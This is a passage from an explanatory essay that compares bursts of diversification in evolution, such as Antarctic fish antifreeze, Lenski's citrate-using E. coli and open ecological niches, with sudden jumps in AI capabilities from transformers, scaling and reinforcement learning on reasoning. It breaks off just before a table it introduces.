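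Near and colleagues attribute the later burst to ice. As Antarctica cooled further, glaciers and icebergs repeatedly scraped the seafloor, killing what lived there and leaving space for survivors to recolonize. The scraping also separated populations, which could then become new species. Near and colleagues caution that many early lineages may have gone extinct, which would hide any earlier burst.

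*Does evolutionary innovation in pharyngeal jaws lead to rapid lineage diversification* sets out a useful test in its study of wrasses. If a large share of a group's species belongs to young, fast-growing branches far from where a trait originated, the trait is a weak explanation for the group's diversity, even if it helped the group get established. By this test, antifreeze is a weak explanation for the diversity of the group that evolved it.

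The genus *Patagonotothen* is another difficulty. *Phylogenomics of an extra-Antarctic notothenioid radiation reveals a previously unrecognized lineage* reports that it has 15 species, more than all but one other notothenioid genus, yet lives almost entirely outside Antarctic waters. Matschiner and colleagues think it once had antifreeze and lost it. The ability to survive in freezing water probably didn't cause this genus to diversify.

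Antifreeze is a key innovation in the ecological sense, because notothenioids could not live in Antarctic waters without it, but it does not explain when most of them diversified.

### Why one radiation is not enough

Biologists often test whether a trait leads to more species by comparing sister lineages, one with the trait and one without. Sister lineages split from the same ancestor, so they are equally old. If the trait has no effect, the lineage with it will still have more species about half the time, so a single pair provides little evidence. The probability of this happening by chance in all of five independent pairs is (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32.

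Toe pads are associated with radiations more consistently than most traits. Matschiner and colleagues point out that anoles have them, and so do geckos, the second most species-rich family of lizards. But if each group had an even chance of radiating without toe pads, both would do so one time in four.

The size of the difference adds some information. If two sister lineages grow at the same constant rates and end up with 101 species between them, every split from 1 and 100 to 100 and 1 is equally likely. The chance that the Antarctic fishes would have 100 of the 101 is therefore 1 in 100. *Diversification in evolutionary arenas* (Nürk, Linder and colleagues, 2020) gives a more extreme example: *Amborella*, a shrub from New Caledonia, is the only species in its lineage, while the sister lineage contains the other 400,000 or so species of flowering plants.

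Such lopsided pairs are good evidence that the lineages differed in something important, but they do not show what it was. Notothenioids differ from their nearest relative in where they live and how they float, as well as in their blood. Biologists also chose to study them partly because they are so diverse, which makes the odds look more impressive than they are.

Antifreeze evolved several times, so notothenioids can be compared with other fish that have it. The eelpout family has more than 200 species, and the cod subfamily with antifreeze has 23. Some herrings, smelts and sculpins also have antifreeze, but Matschiner and colleagues report no substantial radiation among them. They suggest that notothenioids benefited from living on isolated shelves. *Adaptation, diversification and ecological opportunity in the extremophile radiation of Zoarcoidea* (Thacker, 2025) reports that the wider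 group to which eelpouts belong had antifreeze by 25 million years ago, diversified faster from about 18 million years ago, and reached polar and deep waters only 8 to 5 million years ago. Its first burst of diversification was in cold northern seas, before it entered the habitats where antifreeze matters most.

The Cambrian radiation happened only once, but Jablonski and Edie (2023) suggest using less dramatic radiations as natural experiments. After mass extinctions, for example, surviving animals diversified again but did not produce novelty on the scale of new phyla. Those survivors already had Hox genes, and many had eyes, so neither trait is enough to cause a radiation on the Cambrian's scale.

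### Experiments that paleontologists cannot run

AI researchers can test a suspected cause with an ablation experiment, in which they remove or replace one component of a system, retrain the system with everything else the same, and measure the difference. This separates the component's effect from the effects of other changes that happened in the same year. Training with different random seeds also gives them the independent cases that biologists have to search for.

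A biologist could in principle delete the antifreeze genes from a living fish to confirm that they keep it from freezing. That wouldn't show whether antifreeze caused the radiation, because nobody can rerun 10 million years of Antarctic history without it.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran ablations on well-known improvements to language models. They measured each improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute the older method needs to reach the same loss. Most changes, such as better optimizers and different ways of encoding word order, gave a gain of less than 2 on small models.

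The gains also overlapped. The separate gains multiply to 21.7, but all the changes together gave only 7.9. Two improvements may fix the same weakness, in which case the second adds little. A component's effect therefore depends on what else is in the system. For the same reason, a trait that looks important in one lineage might do nothing in another.

### The transformer

Most current language models use the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Its main predecessor was the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network, which reads a text token by token and updates an internal memory as it goes. In a transformer, an operation called self-attention relates every token to every earlier one. This takes about n² comparisons for a text of n tokens, but a chip can make them all at once. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues,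 2025) identifies this parallel processing as the transformer's key benefit, because it lets developers use large amounts of compute efficiently.

Around the same time, the compute behind notable models also grew about fourfold a year, and developers moved to larger collections of text and better training recipes. Sanderson and colleagues estimate from the original translation results that the transformer gave a 20- to 50-fold compute-equivalent gain. But those results compare complete systems, so they share some of the weakness of comparing notothenioids with their nearest relative.

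Gundlach and colleagues ran a more controlled test, training both designs at several sizes and tuning the learning rate for each. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach one loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. When they undid four later refinements to the transformer, loss still fell with compute at nearly the same rate, so the advantage that grew with scale came from the basic design. However, researchers have spent much less effort on scaling LSTMs, and better settings might close some of the gap.

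It is less clear that self-attention was responsible. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) compared transformers with the xLSTM, a modern recurrent design that can process a text in parallel during training. They trained 672 models with up to 7 billion parameters, using the same data and training recipe for both designs. The xLSTM reached a lower loss than the transformer at the same compute, over a range of almost five orders of magnitude.

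Some of the researchers had created the xLSTM, and they used a recipe developed for it, which may have given the xLSTM an advantage. A model with lower loss also may not perform better on every task. But if the result holds up, attention was one of at least two ways to build a language model that scales well, and parallel training may have been the more important trait. Compute-equivalent gain doesn't directly measure that trait, because it counts operations, not how many a developer can run at once.

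### Gains that depend on scale

The growing gap between the two designs has a simple mathematical explanation. In the scaling law L = E + A·C⁻ᵇ, the exponent b sets how quickly loss falls as compute C rises. If an old method has exponent b₁ and a new one has b₂, and both have the same E, the compute-equivalent gain is proportional to

C^(b₂/b₁ − 1)

The gain is the same at every scale if the exponents are equal, but it grows tenfold with every 10,000-fold increase in compute if b₂ exceeds b₁ by 0.25. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) interprets the findings of Gundlach and colleagues as a rise in the exponent, which gives larger models a larger benefit.

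An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a factor of about 3,360 at the scale of 2023 models. The switch from LSTMs to early transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data contributed a factor of 3.7. At small scales, the total gain was less than 100-fold. Their largest model had only 29 million parameters, so the factor of 352 is a long extrapolation, and a modest error in either architecture's scaling exponent would change it greatly.

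If they are right, some of the progress that seems to come from a steady stream of new ideas really comes from using a few old ones in larger models. The apparent pace also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each token. The algorithms seem to improve by about 63 percent a year when the baseline is an LSTM, but compared with ordinary transformers they have a twofold advantage that doesn't grow.

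*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version of this dependence on scale:

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A is greater than T, better algorithms add nothing until compute catches up. The paper also offers another explanation for the pattern. Developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were scaling up and needed such algorithms. With less compute to spend, they might have found methods that help small models more.

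Scale-dependent gains can be hard to predict. Sanderson and colleagues found that methods of this kind made their smallest models worse and matched the baseline only in larger ones. A company that tested new ideas only on small models could therefore discard a good idea.

How abrupt the improvement looks depends partly on when developers switch to the new method. If they switch as soon as it overtakes the old one, loss begins to fall faster. If they wait until it has a twentyfold advantage, switching has the same effect as about two years of growth in compute at the historical rate of 4.1 times a year. So an innovation whose benefits grow smoothly with scale can produce a jump if developers adopt it late.

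### Reinforcement learning on reasoning

Reinforcement learning made it possible to improve a model's reasoning without showing it how to reason. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026) describes how DeepSeek rewarded its R1 model for correct final answers and the required format, but did not grade the intermediate steps. The model still developed behaviors such as checking its own work.

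Several parts of the method already existed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers prompted models to write out intermediate steps, sampled many solutions and kept the most common answer, or trained a model on its own successful reasoning. Other researchers had trained separate models to judge solutions. Reasoning models also think for longer before they answer, so we cannot tell from the acceleration that Epoch AI measured how much reinforcement learning contributed on its own.

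Small experiments separate these causes better. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) compared two models of about 3 billion parameters given identical reinforcement learning on Countdown, a number puzzle. Alibaba's Qwen improved far more than Meta's Llama. Before this training, Qwen already tended to check its work, back up after mistakes, set subgoals and work backwards from the target, while Llama did not. After training on examples of these habits, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. The cheap success of TinyZero, which also used Qwen and Countdown, therefore probably depended a good deal on the choice of model.

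Researchers also dispute whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. To tell these apart, they often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, this is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model with a 5 percent chance per attempt has a 99.9 percent chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts. Training that raises p to 80 percent makes the model much more useful to someone who asks once, but hardly changes pass@128.

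The most controlled test of this is by Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They built small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. On those problems, reinforcement learning raised the success rate for single attempts but not pass@128. When they instead used problems with 11 to 14 operations for reinforcement learning, which the models could sometimes solve, pass@128 rose on these and on longer problems. Both sides of the dispute may therefore be right about different tasks.

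In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues moved the same kind of arithmetic problem to a new setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. Reinforcement learning failed to transfer the skill when the new setting made up 0 or 0.1 percent of the pretraining data. It succeeded at 1 percent, even on problems with 20 operations, although the pretraining examples from the new setting had only two. These models had just 100 million parameters and were trained only on arithmetic problems, so the 1 percent figure may not apply to larger ones. But if large models behave similarly, a small change in pretraining data could lead to a sudden gain months later, and outsiders would credit the reinforcement learning.

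## Why new traits and abilities can lie unused

In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a small share of the pretraining data determined whether later reinforcement learning would work. Biologists use the term potentiation for an early change like this, which makes a later novelty possible or more likely without producing it. If radiations depend on potentiation, some of the most important changes may happen in the long quiet period before the burst.

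### From potentiation to innovation

Erwin divides the history of a new trait into potentiation, novelty and innovation. In a review of Erwin's book *The Origins of the New* for the Santa Fe Institute, Kempes describes potentiation as small events that open up radically new possibilities. A novelty is a feature that ancestral species lacked. In *The topology of evolutionary novelty and innovation in macroevolution* (2017), Erwin gives the feather as an example and says that a new sort of feather would not count. A novelty becomes an innovation when removing the organisms that have it would noticeably change the ecological relationships around them. Erwin adapted the distinction between novelty and innovation from the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who separated inventing a thing from making it succeed.

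Grasses were an evolutionary novelty long before they became an ecologically important innovation. They first appeared about 55 million years ago, according to Nautilus, and Erwin notes that their main branches existed at least 25 million years before grasslands became widespread. Sediments from the interval contain phytoliths, tiny bodies of silica that only grasses make, so missing fossils don't explain this gap, though they might explain a similar gap for the earliest animals. Erwin suspects that such lags are more common than they seem, because paleontologists usually count kinds of organisms rather than measure how abundant each kind was.

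Erwin's example of potentiation is the distal enhancer. An enhancer is a short stretch of DNA that, when active, prompts the cell to start reading a gene. In most organisms enhancers sit close to their gene, but animals also have distal ones, which can be tens of thousands of DNA letters away. With several distal enhancers, an animal can use one gene in many parts of its body, which takes fewer resources than keeping a separate copy for each part. Erwin tells Nautilus that all animals have distal enhancers, but that sponges, jellyfish and corals don't use them, while insects, molluscs and vertebrates use them constantly.

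The length of that delay depends on which molecular clock estimates are used. If distal enhancers arose with the first animals and came into use with the first bilaterians, the delay was about 20 million years by the youngest estimates in the earlier table and about 110 million by the oldest.

In an interview with Nautilus, Erwin answers "No" when asked whether anyone can identify potentiation before the novelty it enables. He could mean that nobody can call a change the potentiation of something that has not happened yet, which is true by definition. He could also mean that nobody could have found out beforehand that the change had raised the odds of the novelty. This second claim is more interesting, and experiments can provide evidence about it.

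### Waiting for a mutation or for an environment

Other traits already work but lie unused because nothing in the organism's surroundings makes them useful. The evolutionary biologist Andreas Wagner calls these latent traits in *The White-Knight Hypothesis, or Does the Environment Limit Innovations?* The title refers to Lewis Carroll's White Knight, who fits his horse with anklets to protect it from shark bites.

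Bacteria have many abilities they don't use. Some bacteria from 5,000-year-old permafrost can live on amikacin, a partly synthetic antibiotic, as their only source of carbon. Researchers also bred a bacterium to grow well on the sugar xylose and found that it grew equally well on arabinose, a sugar that its ancestor could not use and that was absent from the experiment. Some of these abilities come from enzymes that weakly drive other reactions besides their main one. About 37 percent of the metabolic enzymes in the gut bacterium *E. coli* do this, and according to work Wagner cites, the side reactions would let it survive in 19 more environments.

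Wagner therefore distinguishes innovation that waits for a mutation from innovation that waits for a change in the environment. A simplified version of his model shows when each should be more common. Suppose there are U possible nutrients. An organism can live on any one of them with probability p, and its surroundings contain any one of them with probability q, all independently. Then on average there are

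Up(1 − q) nutrients that it could use but never meets, and

Uq(1 − p) nutrients that it meets but cannot use.

Latent abilities outnumber unused foods whenever p is larger than q. With 100 nutrients, a p of 0.3 and a q of 0.1, the organism has 27 latent abilities and only 7 unused foods, so most of its new ways of feeding would have to wait for a new food to appear in the environment. If the organism could use few nutrients and its environment contained many, most would have to wait for mutations.

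Wagner proposes measuring both numbers in microbes. Laboratories already sell plates with hundreds of small wells, each holding a different nutrient, for testing what a microbe can live on. It is harder to find out which nutrients its natural surroundings contain, but one study did so for 52 carbon sources that grassland roots release into the soil. He concedes that there may never be more than anecdotes for fossils and technology. One of his anecdotes is the wheel in ancient Mesoamerica, where people put it on toys and ritual objects but not on carts, probably because the terrain was rough and they had no large draught animals.

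Unused traits can become useful abruptly because an environment can change much faster than new mutations arise. Where such traits are common, a single outside change could make many of them useful at once.

### Twelve flasks of bacteria

Wagner's main example of waiting for a mutation comes from the longest-running experiment in evolution. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from one clone. Every day his laboratory moved 1 percent of each population into fresh medium, where the bacteria doubled six or seven times. Every 500 generations it froze a sample that it could later revive. The bacteria lived on glucose, but the medium also held about twelve times as much citrate, left over from a 1950 recipe. *E. coli* cannot normally feed on citrate when oxygen is present, so this large supply of food went unused.

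Blount's doctoral dissertation, *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (2011), describes how the laboratory discovered that one population had evolved the ability to feed on citrate. In January 2003 a researcher noticed that one flask was much cloudier than the rest. Cloudiness had always been a sign of contamination, so the laboratory threw the population away and restarted it from a sample frozen at generation 33,000. Within three weeks the new flask was cloudy too, and this time tests showed that it contained Lenski's *E. coli*, feeding on citrate. A few such cells were already present in older samples from generation 31,500. None of the other eleven populations has evolved the ability, even after more than 60,000 generations.

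The trait might have needed one extremely rare mutation, which could have occurred in any population at any time. Or earlier mutations might have prepared this population, so that an ordinary mutation was enough. To distinguish between these explanations, Blount restarted evolution from frozen samples taken at different points in the population's past. If the cause was one rare mutation, old and recent samples should have been equally likely to evolve the trait.

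Blount found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells from 60 clones of the first 15,000 generations. *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (Blount, Barrick and colleagues, 2012) reports that replays from 270 clones produced 17 new citrate users in total. These came from 13 clones, all from generation 20,000 or later. By then the population had split into several long-lived branches, and most of the new citrate users came from one of them.

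| Branch of the population | Clones replayed | Clones that gave rise to citrate users |
|---|---|---|
| Early branch, last seen at generation 15,000 | 16 | 0 |
| Branch 1 | 55 | 2 |
| Branch 2 | 97 | 2 |
| Branch 3, where citrate use first evolved | 37 | 8 |

The table leaves out clones that the researchers could not place on a branch, including one of the 13. A gap this large between branch 3 and the other two late branches would arise by chance about 3 times in 10,000. Blount and colleagues infer that at least two preparatory mutations occurred, one before the three late branches separated and another within branch 3.

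The mutation that switched the trait on was a copying error that duplicated a stretch of 2,933 DNA letters. *E. coli* already had a gene for a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but the gene was silent in the presence of oxygen. The duplication put one copy of the gene next to a switch that works when oxygen is present. When Blount and colleagues built the same arrangement into a prepared clone, the clone could barely use citrate. After the glucose ran out, it took more than 60 hours to start growing again, whereas bacteria in the experiment were transferred to fresh medium every 24 hours. The clone's advantage over its parent was 1 percent.

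Further mutations then strengthened the trait, partly by adding more copies of the new arrangement, and the population had grown several-fold by about generation 33,000. In Erwin's terms, the novelty became an innovation within about 1,500 generations, or less than eight months. Before that, the population had gone more than 30,000 generations without the trait.

To test what the earlier mutations had done, Blount and colleagues put many copies of the arrangement into the ancestor and into one clone from each late branch. All four could then grow on citrate, but only the clone from branch 3 did so quickly and reliably. The earlier mutations had therefore made the final mutation more useful. In the replays, many different mutations switched on the same gene, so the earlier mutations do not seem to have worked mainly by making one particular copying error more likely.

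### The arithmetic of two rare steps

Potentiation changes how the chance of success grows with time. Suppose a first step happens at a small constant rate a, and a second step can happen only after it, at rate b. If the first step comes at time s, the chance that the second follows by time t is about b(t − s). Adding this up over every possible s gives

∫₀ᵗ a·b(t − s) ds = abt²/2

When success takes a single rare step, doubling the time roughly doubles the chance of success. With two steps, the chance rises about fourfold, and with three, about eightfold. If a and b are both 1 in 100,000 generations, the chance of completing both steps is 0.5 percent after 10,000 generations, 1.8 percent after 20,000 and 6.2 percent after 40,000. The growth eventually slows because a chance cannot exceed one. A long wait without success is therefore weaker evidence against later success than it would be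 for a single step, because the first step may already have happened.

Lenski's twelve populations are too few to show this curve. Suppose each had a 1 in 12 chance of evolving the ability to use citrate by generation 31,500. By generation 60,000, a one-step process would on average have produced about two populations that use citrate, and a process with two equally rare steps would have produced about three. Only one population had actually done so by then, which would not be surprising under either process. Researchers needed the frozen samples to show that the trait depended on earlier mutations.

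The formula also treats the first step as permanent and the second as equally useful whenever it comes, and later work casts doubt on both assumptions. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, inserted a single copy of the citrate switch into the ancestor and into 23 later clones that could not use citrate. The ancestor seemed to gain about 1 percent in fitness, which is close to the smallest difference the method can detect. But the switch reduced fitness in 11 of the 23 later clones, in five of them by more than 20 percent. So part of the population moved away from the trait as it evolved, although some lineages later recovered.

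Leon and colleagues think that competition blocked citrate use early on. In the first few thousand generations, mutations that improved growth on glucose brought much larger gains than weak citrate use, and a cell with a 1 percent advantage would have died out among rivals with 10 percent. Weak citrate users could last long enough to improve only when those gains had become scarce.

The preparatory mutations were probably useful for another reason in the meantime. According to *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation*, some bacteria in this population had adapted early to feed on acetate, a waste product of their neighbours. That seems to have altered their metabolism so that access to citrate went from harmful to slightly helpful.

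Wagner's standard example of waiting for a mutation was also partly a wait for a suitable environment. *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, a letter from critics of the usual account, reports experiments in which citrate was the only source of carbon. Citrate users arose within 12 to 100 generations, through the same kind of mutation as in Lenski's flask. With no other food available, even a weak ability to use citrate was a large advantage. This doesn't overturn the replays, in which late clones did better than early ones under the same conditions.

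### Abilities that arrive at random

AI researchers save checkpoints during training, so they can also go back to earlier versions of a model, the equivalent of frozen ancestors. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied five sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They used ten random seeds at each size and 154 checkpoints from each run. Zhao and colleagues had shown that the seed can determine whether a model acquires a skill at all, and Baherwani and colleagues examined when models acquire skills.

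The tasks were simple, such as continuing a numbered list or supplying the missing last token when a string of text was repeated. The researchers counted an ability as present once the model gave the right token the highest probability.

Models of the same size learned to complete the repeated string at very different points in training, depending on the seed. Some of the smaller models never learned it, while all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. The probability of the right token stayed very low for most of the run and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. Since probability is continuous, the jump did not come from all-or-nothing scoring.

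Baherwani and colleagues traced the jumps to attention. A transformer has many attention heads, and each has an attention pattern, the set of weights that determine how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes the current one. To complete a repeated string, the model needed at least two kinds of head, one that attends to the previous token and one that finds the token to copy. The patterns of these heads were nearly uniform before the jump and concentrated on a few tokens afterwards.

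The researchers then took the last checkpoint without the ability and forced up to 16 of its heads to use the next checkpoint's attention patterns, changing nothing else. The earlier model could then do most of what the later one could, so the rest of the network could already use these patterns before the model had learned to produce them.

Transplanting the patterns resembles putting the citrate switch into a prepared clone, but on a much shorter timescale. For most of training the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the experiment shows that a model was ready less than 1 percent of a full run before the ability appeared. Branches of Lenski's population were ready more than 10,000 generations before the ability evolved, about a third of the whole wait. Baherwani and colleagues did not report how far back the transplanted patterns would still have worked. If they worked halfway back through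 training, the evidence for long potentiation in language models would be much stronger.

The researchers also trained small transformers on artificial puzzles for which they knew the correct attention pattern. In one, each cell in a row took its next value from itself and its two neighbours. The rule for which cells to attend to was the same for rows of any length, but the models took longer to learn longer rows, and with 512 cells they made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers nudged the attention heads towards the correct pattern, the loss began to fall after about 100 steps, so the obstacle had been finding that pattern.

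These results come from models with under half a billion parameters and cover skills that current systems have had for years. Models also learned individual examples of the same task suddenly but at different times within a single training run, so scores on a benchmark with hundreds of questions would rise more smoothly than performance on any one question. It is unknown whether harder abilities, such as planning a large piece of software, arrive in the same way.

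### Recognising potentiation in advance

These experiments support part of Erwin's answer to Nautilus. In both cases, the researchers recognised the preparation because they had already seen its results. Blount and colleagues knew of no visible property that distinguished prepared clones, so they had to let the clones evolve and see which succeeded. The attention patterns that revived Pythia's earlier checkpoints came from later checkpoints of the same run.

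But once researchers know the final step, they can use it as a test. Leon and colleagues could measure how any clone would respond to the citrate switch, regardless of what its descendants later did. Someone could insert the same switch into the eleven populations that still cannot use citrate and rank them by how much they gain. The ranking would be a forecast that the populations' later evolution could prove wrong. In the artificial puzzles, Baherwani and colleagues similarly supplied the right attention pattern without waiting for any model to learn it.

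So Erwin's "No" seems too strong for a known ability with a known mechanism. It may well hold for abilities nobody has thought of, because nobody would know which switch to insert. Forecasts of AI fall in between. People can name many abilities they expect or fear, but they rarely know what would have to change inside a model to produce them.

Random timing is a separate obstacle, and repeating the training run helps with it. After ten runs with different random seeds, a developer still cannot predict when the next run will acquire a skill, but can roughly estimate the odds. Developers may also be able to improve those odds. When Baherwani and colleagues briefly trained some models on artificial patterns before showing them any text, those models tended to learn sooner how to repeat a phrase from earlier in the text. They did not consistently learn to continue a list sooner, and both results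 are tentative because the experiment used only four seeds.

### Abilities a model already has

A finished model can have latent abilities in Wagner's sense. A better prompt or a new tool corresponds to the new environment, and the model's parameters stay the same. Further training is more like a mutation because it changes the parameters. But if very little training produces a large gain, most of the ability was probably already there.

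*s1: Simple test-time scaling* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is a good example of both. The researchers took a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that solved 8 of the 30 problems in a 2024 mathematics competition. They trained it on just 1,000 questions with worked reasoning, which took 26 minutes on 16 chips, and it then solved 15. A thousand examples are far too few to teach competition mathematics from scratch. Then, without changing the parameters, they added the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop thinking. This raised the score to 17, though a gain of two problems could easily be luck.

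Tools can have a similar effect. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its o4-mini model scored 92.7 percent on the 2025 edition of the competition without tools and 99.5 percent when it could run Python code. It went from missing about one problem in 14 to one in 200. OpenAI had trained the model to use tools, so this ability was not entirely latent, but anyone who tested the model without Python would have underestimated it.

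*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning with random rewards to train a Qwen mathematics model. The model still improved by 21 percentage points on a standard test, compared with 29 points when correct answers were rewarded. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the training must have brought out something the model already had. Shao and colleagues point to its habit of reasoning in computer code, which became more frequent. Llama and OLMo models, from other developers, gained little or nothing from the same training.

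*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that some of what looked like a latent ability to reason may have been memory of the answers. Given the first 60 percent of a question from that test, the Qwen model could reproduce the rest word for word more than half the time, so it had almost certainly seen the questions in pretraining. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only accurate rewards improved its performance.

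Latent abilities make abrupt gains easier, because a prompting trick takes almost no effort to copy and can improve many models in the same week. If a new technique brings out abilities that models already have, scores should jump once and then keep rising at the old pace. Epoch AI found a jump when reasoning models arrived, followed by a trend two to three times as steep as before. A single release of latent ability could explain the jump, but latent ability could explain the steeper trend only if the techniques for drawing it out kept improving or pretraining kept adding more of it.

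### Slow adoption

An ability can also be well known but little used. Grasses had this kind of delay, between novelty and innovation, and it is weak evidence of what AI systems can do. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reported in December that about a quarter of US businesses were using AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures, and that the share was rising gradually. Among computing and publishing firms, it was above 60 percent.

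Nearly all of these businesses can buy the same models on the same day, so the date an ability appeared cannot explain why some industries are so far ahead. Part of the difference may be that current models are better at writing code than at, say, running a restaurant. Much of the rest probably comes from the cost of reorganising work, legal worries, and managers who have not tried the systems recently. Wagner makes a similar point about the light bulb, which could not succeed until power stations and cables existed to supply it.

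Adoption and ability can therefore change at different speeds. AI use rose gradually while benchmark scores accelerated. Conversely, if a popular accounting program added an AI assistant, the share of businesses using AI might jump in a month when no model improved. The survey figure also counts a business that occasionally tries a chatbot the same as one that has rebuilt its operations around AI.

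Retesting an old model can distinguish slow adoption from latent ability. If a 2024 model can use ordinary prompts to do a task that a company first automated in 2026, the delay was due to slow adoption, and the old model serves the same purpose as phytoliths in sediment. If the model needs newer prompts or tools, at least part of the delay was the time it took to find them.

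## Open niches and growth in variety

Organisms may have a working trait but not use it until they reach resources that few competitors are using. The paleontologist George Gaylord Simpson made such openings central to his theory of radiations in the 1940s. He called a set of similar niches an adaptive zone, and considered a zone open if it was empty or had so few occupants that newcomers faced little competition. Biologists now call such an opening an ecological opportunity. *How to Investigate the Origins of Novelty* (Martin, McGirr and colleagues, 2020) lists new environments, mass extinctions and key innovations as its three usual sources.

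An open niche may be enough for one new species but not for a radiation. Wellborn and Langerhans (2014) argue in *Ecological opportunity and the adaptive diversification of lineages* that a lineage must be able to survive in the new conditions, and that those conditions must favour more variety within it. If a warmer climate made smaller bodies better for every member of a lineage, they would all evolve smaller bodies and the lineage would not split. But when marine sticklebacks colonize a lake with different predators, selection there favours lighter armour while the sea still favours heavy plates, so the populations diverge.

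### Where openings come from

As the Andes rose, they added cool, high habitats to a region of tropical lowlands. *A global perspective on adaptive radiation* (Stroud, Day and colleagues, 2025) describes research on the anole lizards that moved in. Species at similar altitudes evolved similar tolerance of heat and cold, and cold tolerance evolved more than once. Lizards suited to one band of altitude probably spread less into the next, which helps populations become separate species.

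Mammals are the standard example of a group that diversified after losing its competitors. Most Cretaceous mammals were small. An asteroid struck 66 million years ago, and every group of dinosaurs except birds died out. Within about 16 million years, mammals included bats, early whales and large plant-eaters. The timing fits the idea that mammals diversified because they had less competition, but the extinction also removed predators and changed the vegetation, which may have contributed.

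Ichthyosaurs, a group of marine reptiles, appeared after an even larger extinction at the end of the Permian period, about 252 million years ago. Moon and Stubbs (2020), in *Early high rates and disparity in the evolution of ichthyosaurs*, found that the group's disparity and rate of evolution both peaked in the Triassic, the next period, and then fell for a long time.

For early land vertebrates, the new trait was the ability to feed on plants. The first plant-eaters had few rivals. *Rates of morphological evolution in Captorhinidae* reports that only 4 percent of the plants in one Carboniferous flora showed signs of chewing by arthropods. Stroud and colleagues describe research showing that a wide range of jaw shapes evolved after the switch to plants, not after the earlier move onto land.

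The plant-eating niche had stayed open for a long time. *A comprehensive phylogeny and revised taxonomy of Diadectomorpha* counts five groups that independently began eating plants in quick succession, about 100 million years after the first four-limbed vertebrates outside the sea. The close timing suggests an outside trigger or some preparation the groups shared. The presence of plants alone can't have been the trigger, since they had grown on land throughout that time. Even after these changes, plant-eaters remained rare until the middle Permian.

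Ecological opportunity is hard to test because biologists often recognize an open niche only after a species has filled it. Pupfishes make it easier to test because these small fish live in many similar salty lakes around the Caribbean but have radiated in only two places. On San Salvador Island in the Bahamas, a generalist ancestor gave rise to one species that eats snails and another that bites scales off other fish, all within 15,000 years. Martin and colleagues estimate that jaws there diversified more than 1,400 times faster than on neighbouring islands.

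Yet the lakes on seven neighbouring islands were about as large and deep as those on San Salvador, and had equally few competing fish. The only ecological difference the researchers found was a few extra species of algae on San Salvador, which made up less than 1 percent of the algae by mass. They conclude that opportunity was necessary for the radiation but does not fully explain it.

### Growth towards a ceiling

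The simplest model of a radiation into open niches is the logistic equation:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

Here N is the number of kinds, K is the number there is room for, and r is the net rate at which each kind would produce new ones if every niche were open. The factor 1 − N/K is the share of niches still open. It starts close to 1, so growth is almost exponential at first. As N approaches K, fewer niches are left for new kinds, and growth slows to a stop.

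Suppose that r is 0.5 per million years, K is 100, and the radiation starts from one kind.

| Million years | Number of kinds | Net growth per existing kind, per million years | Net growth in total, per million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 7.0 | 25 | 0.38 | 9.4 |
| 9.2 | 50 | 0.25 | 12.5 |
| 11.4 | 75 | 0.13 | 9.4 |
| 18.4 | 99 | 0.005 | 0.5 |

The growth rate per kind is highest at the start and falls from then on. The total number of kinds follows an S-shaped curve and grows fastest when it reaches half its maximum. Someone who looked only at the total would date the burst to about 9 million years after the start and might look for a cause at that time, even though the niches had been open all along.

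A slowdown in diversification does not prove that niches filled up. Groups that survive to the present tend to have diversified unusually fast early on, an effect called the "push of the past", so their rates appear to slow later even without a limit on the number of species. Where there is a limit, K, it may also rise during a radiation, since organisms create niches for one another.

### Early bursts in living and extinct groups

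The logistic equation describes the number of kinds, but Simpson's idea also implies that lineages should change form quickly while a zone is empty and more slowly as it fills, a pattern called an early burst. Harmon, Losos and colleagues (2010), in *Early Bursts of Body Size and Shape Evolution Are Rare*, looked for this pattern in 49 groups of living animals, including Darwin's finches, Caribbean anoles and African cichlid fishes.

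They combined each group's dated family tree with the sizes and shapes of its living species, then compared three models. In the first, a trait changes randomly at a constant rate. In the second, it also changes randomly but tends to return to a particular value. In the third, the rate of random change declines exponentially, as it might when niches fill.

The models predict different amounts of variety among close relatives. After an early burst, species that separated recently should be very similar, because most of the change happened before they split. If traits keep returning to a preferred value, a young branch can be almost as varied as the whole group. The table shows how many groups of at least 10 species fit each model best.

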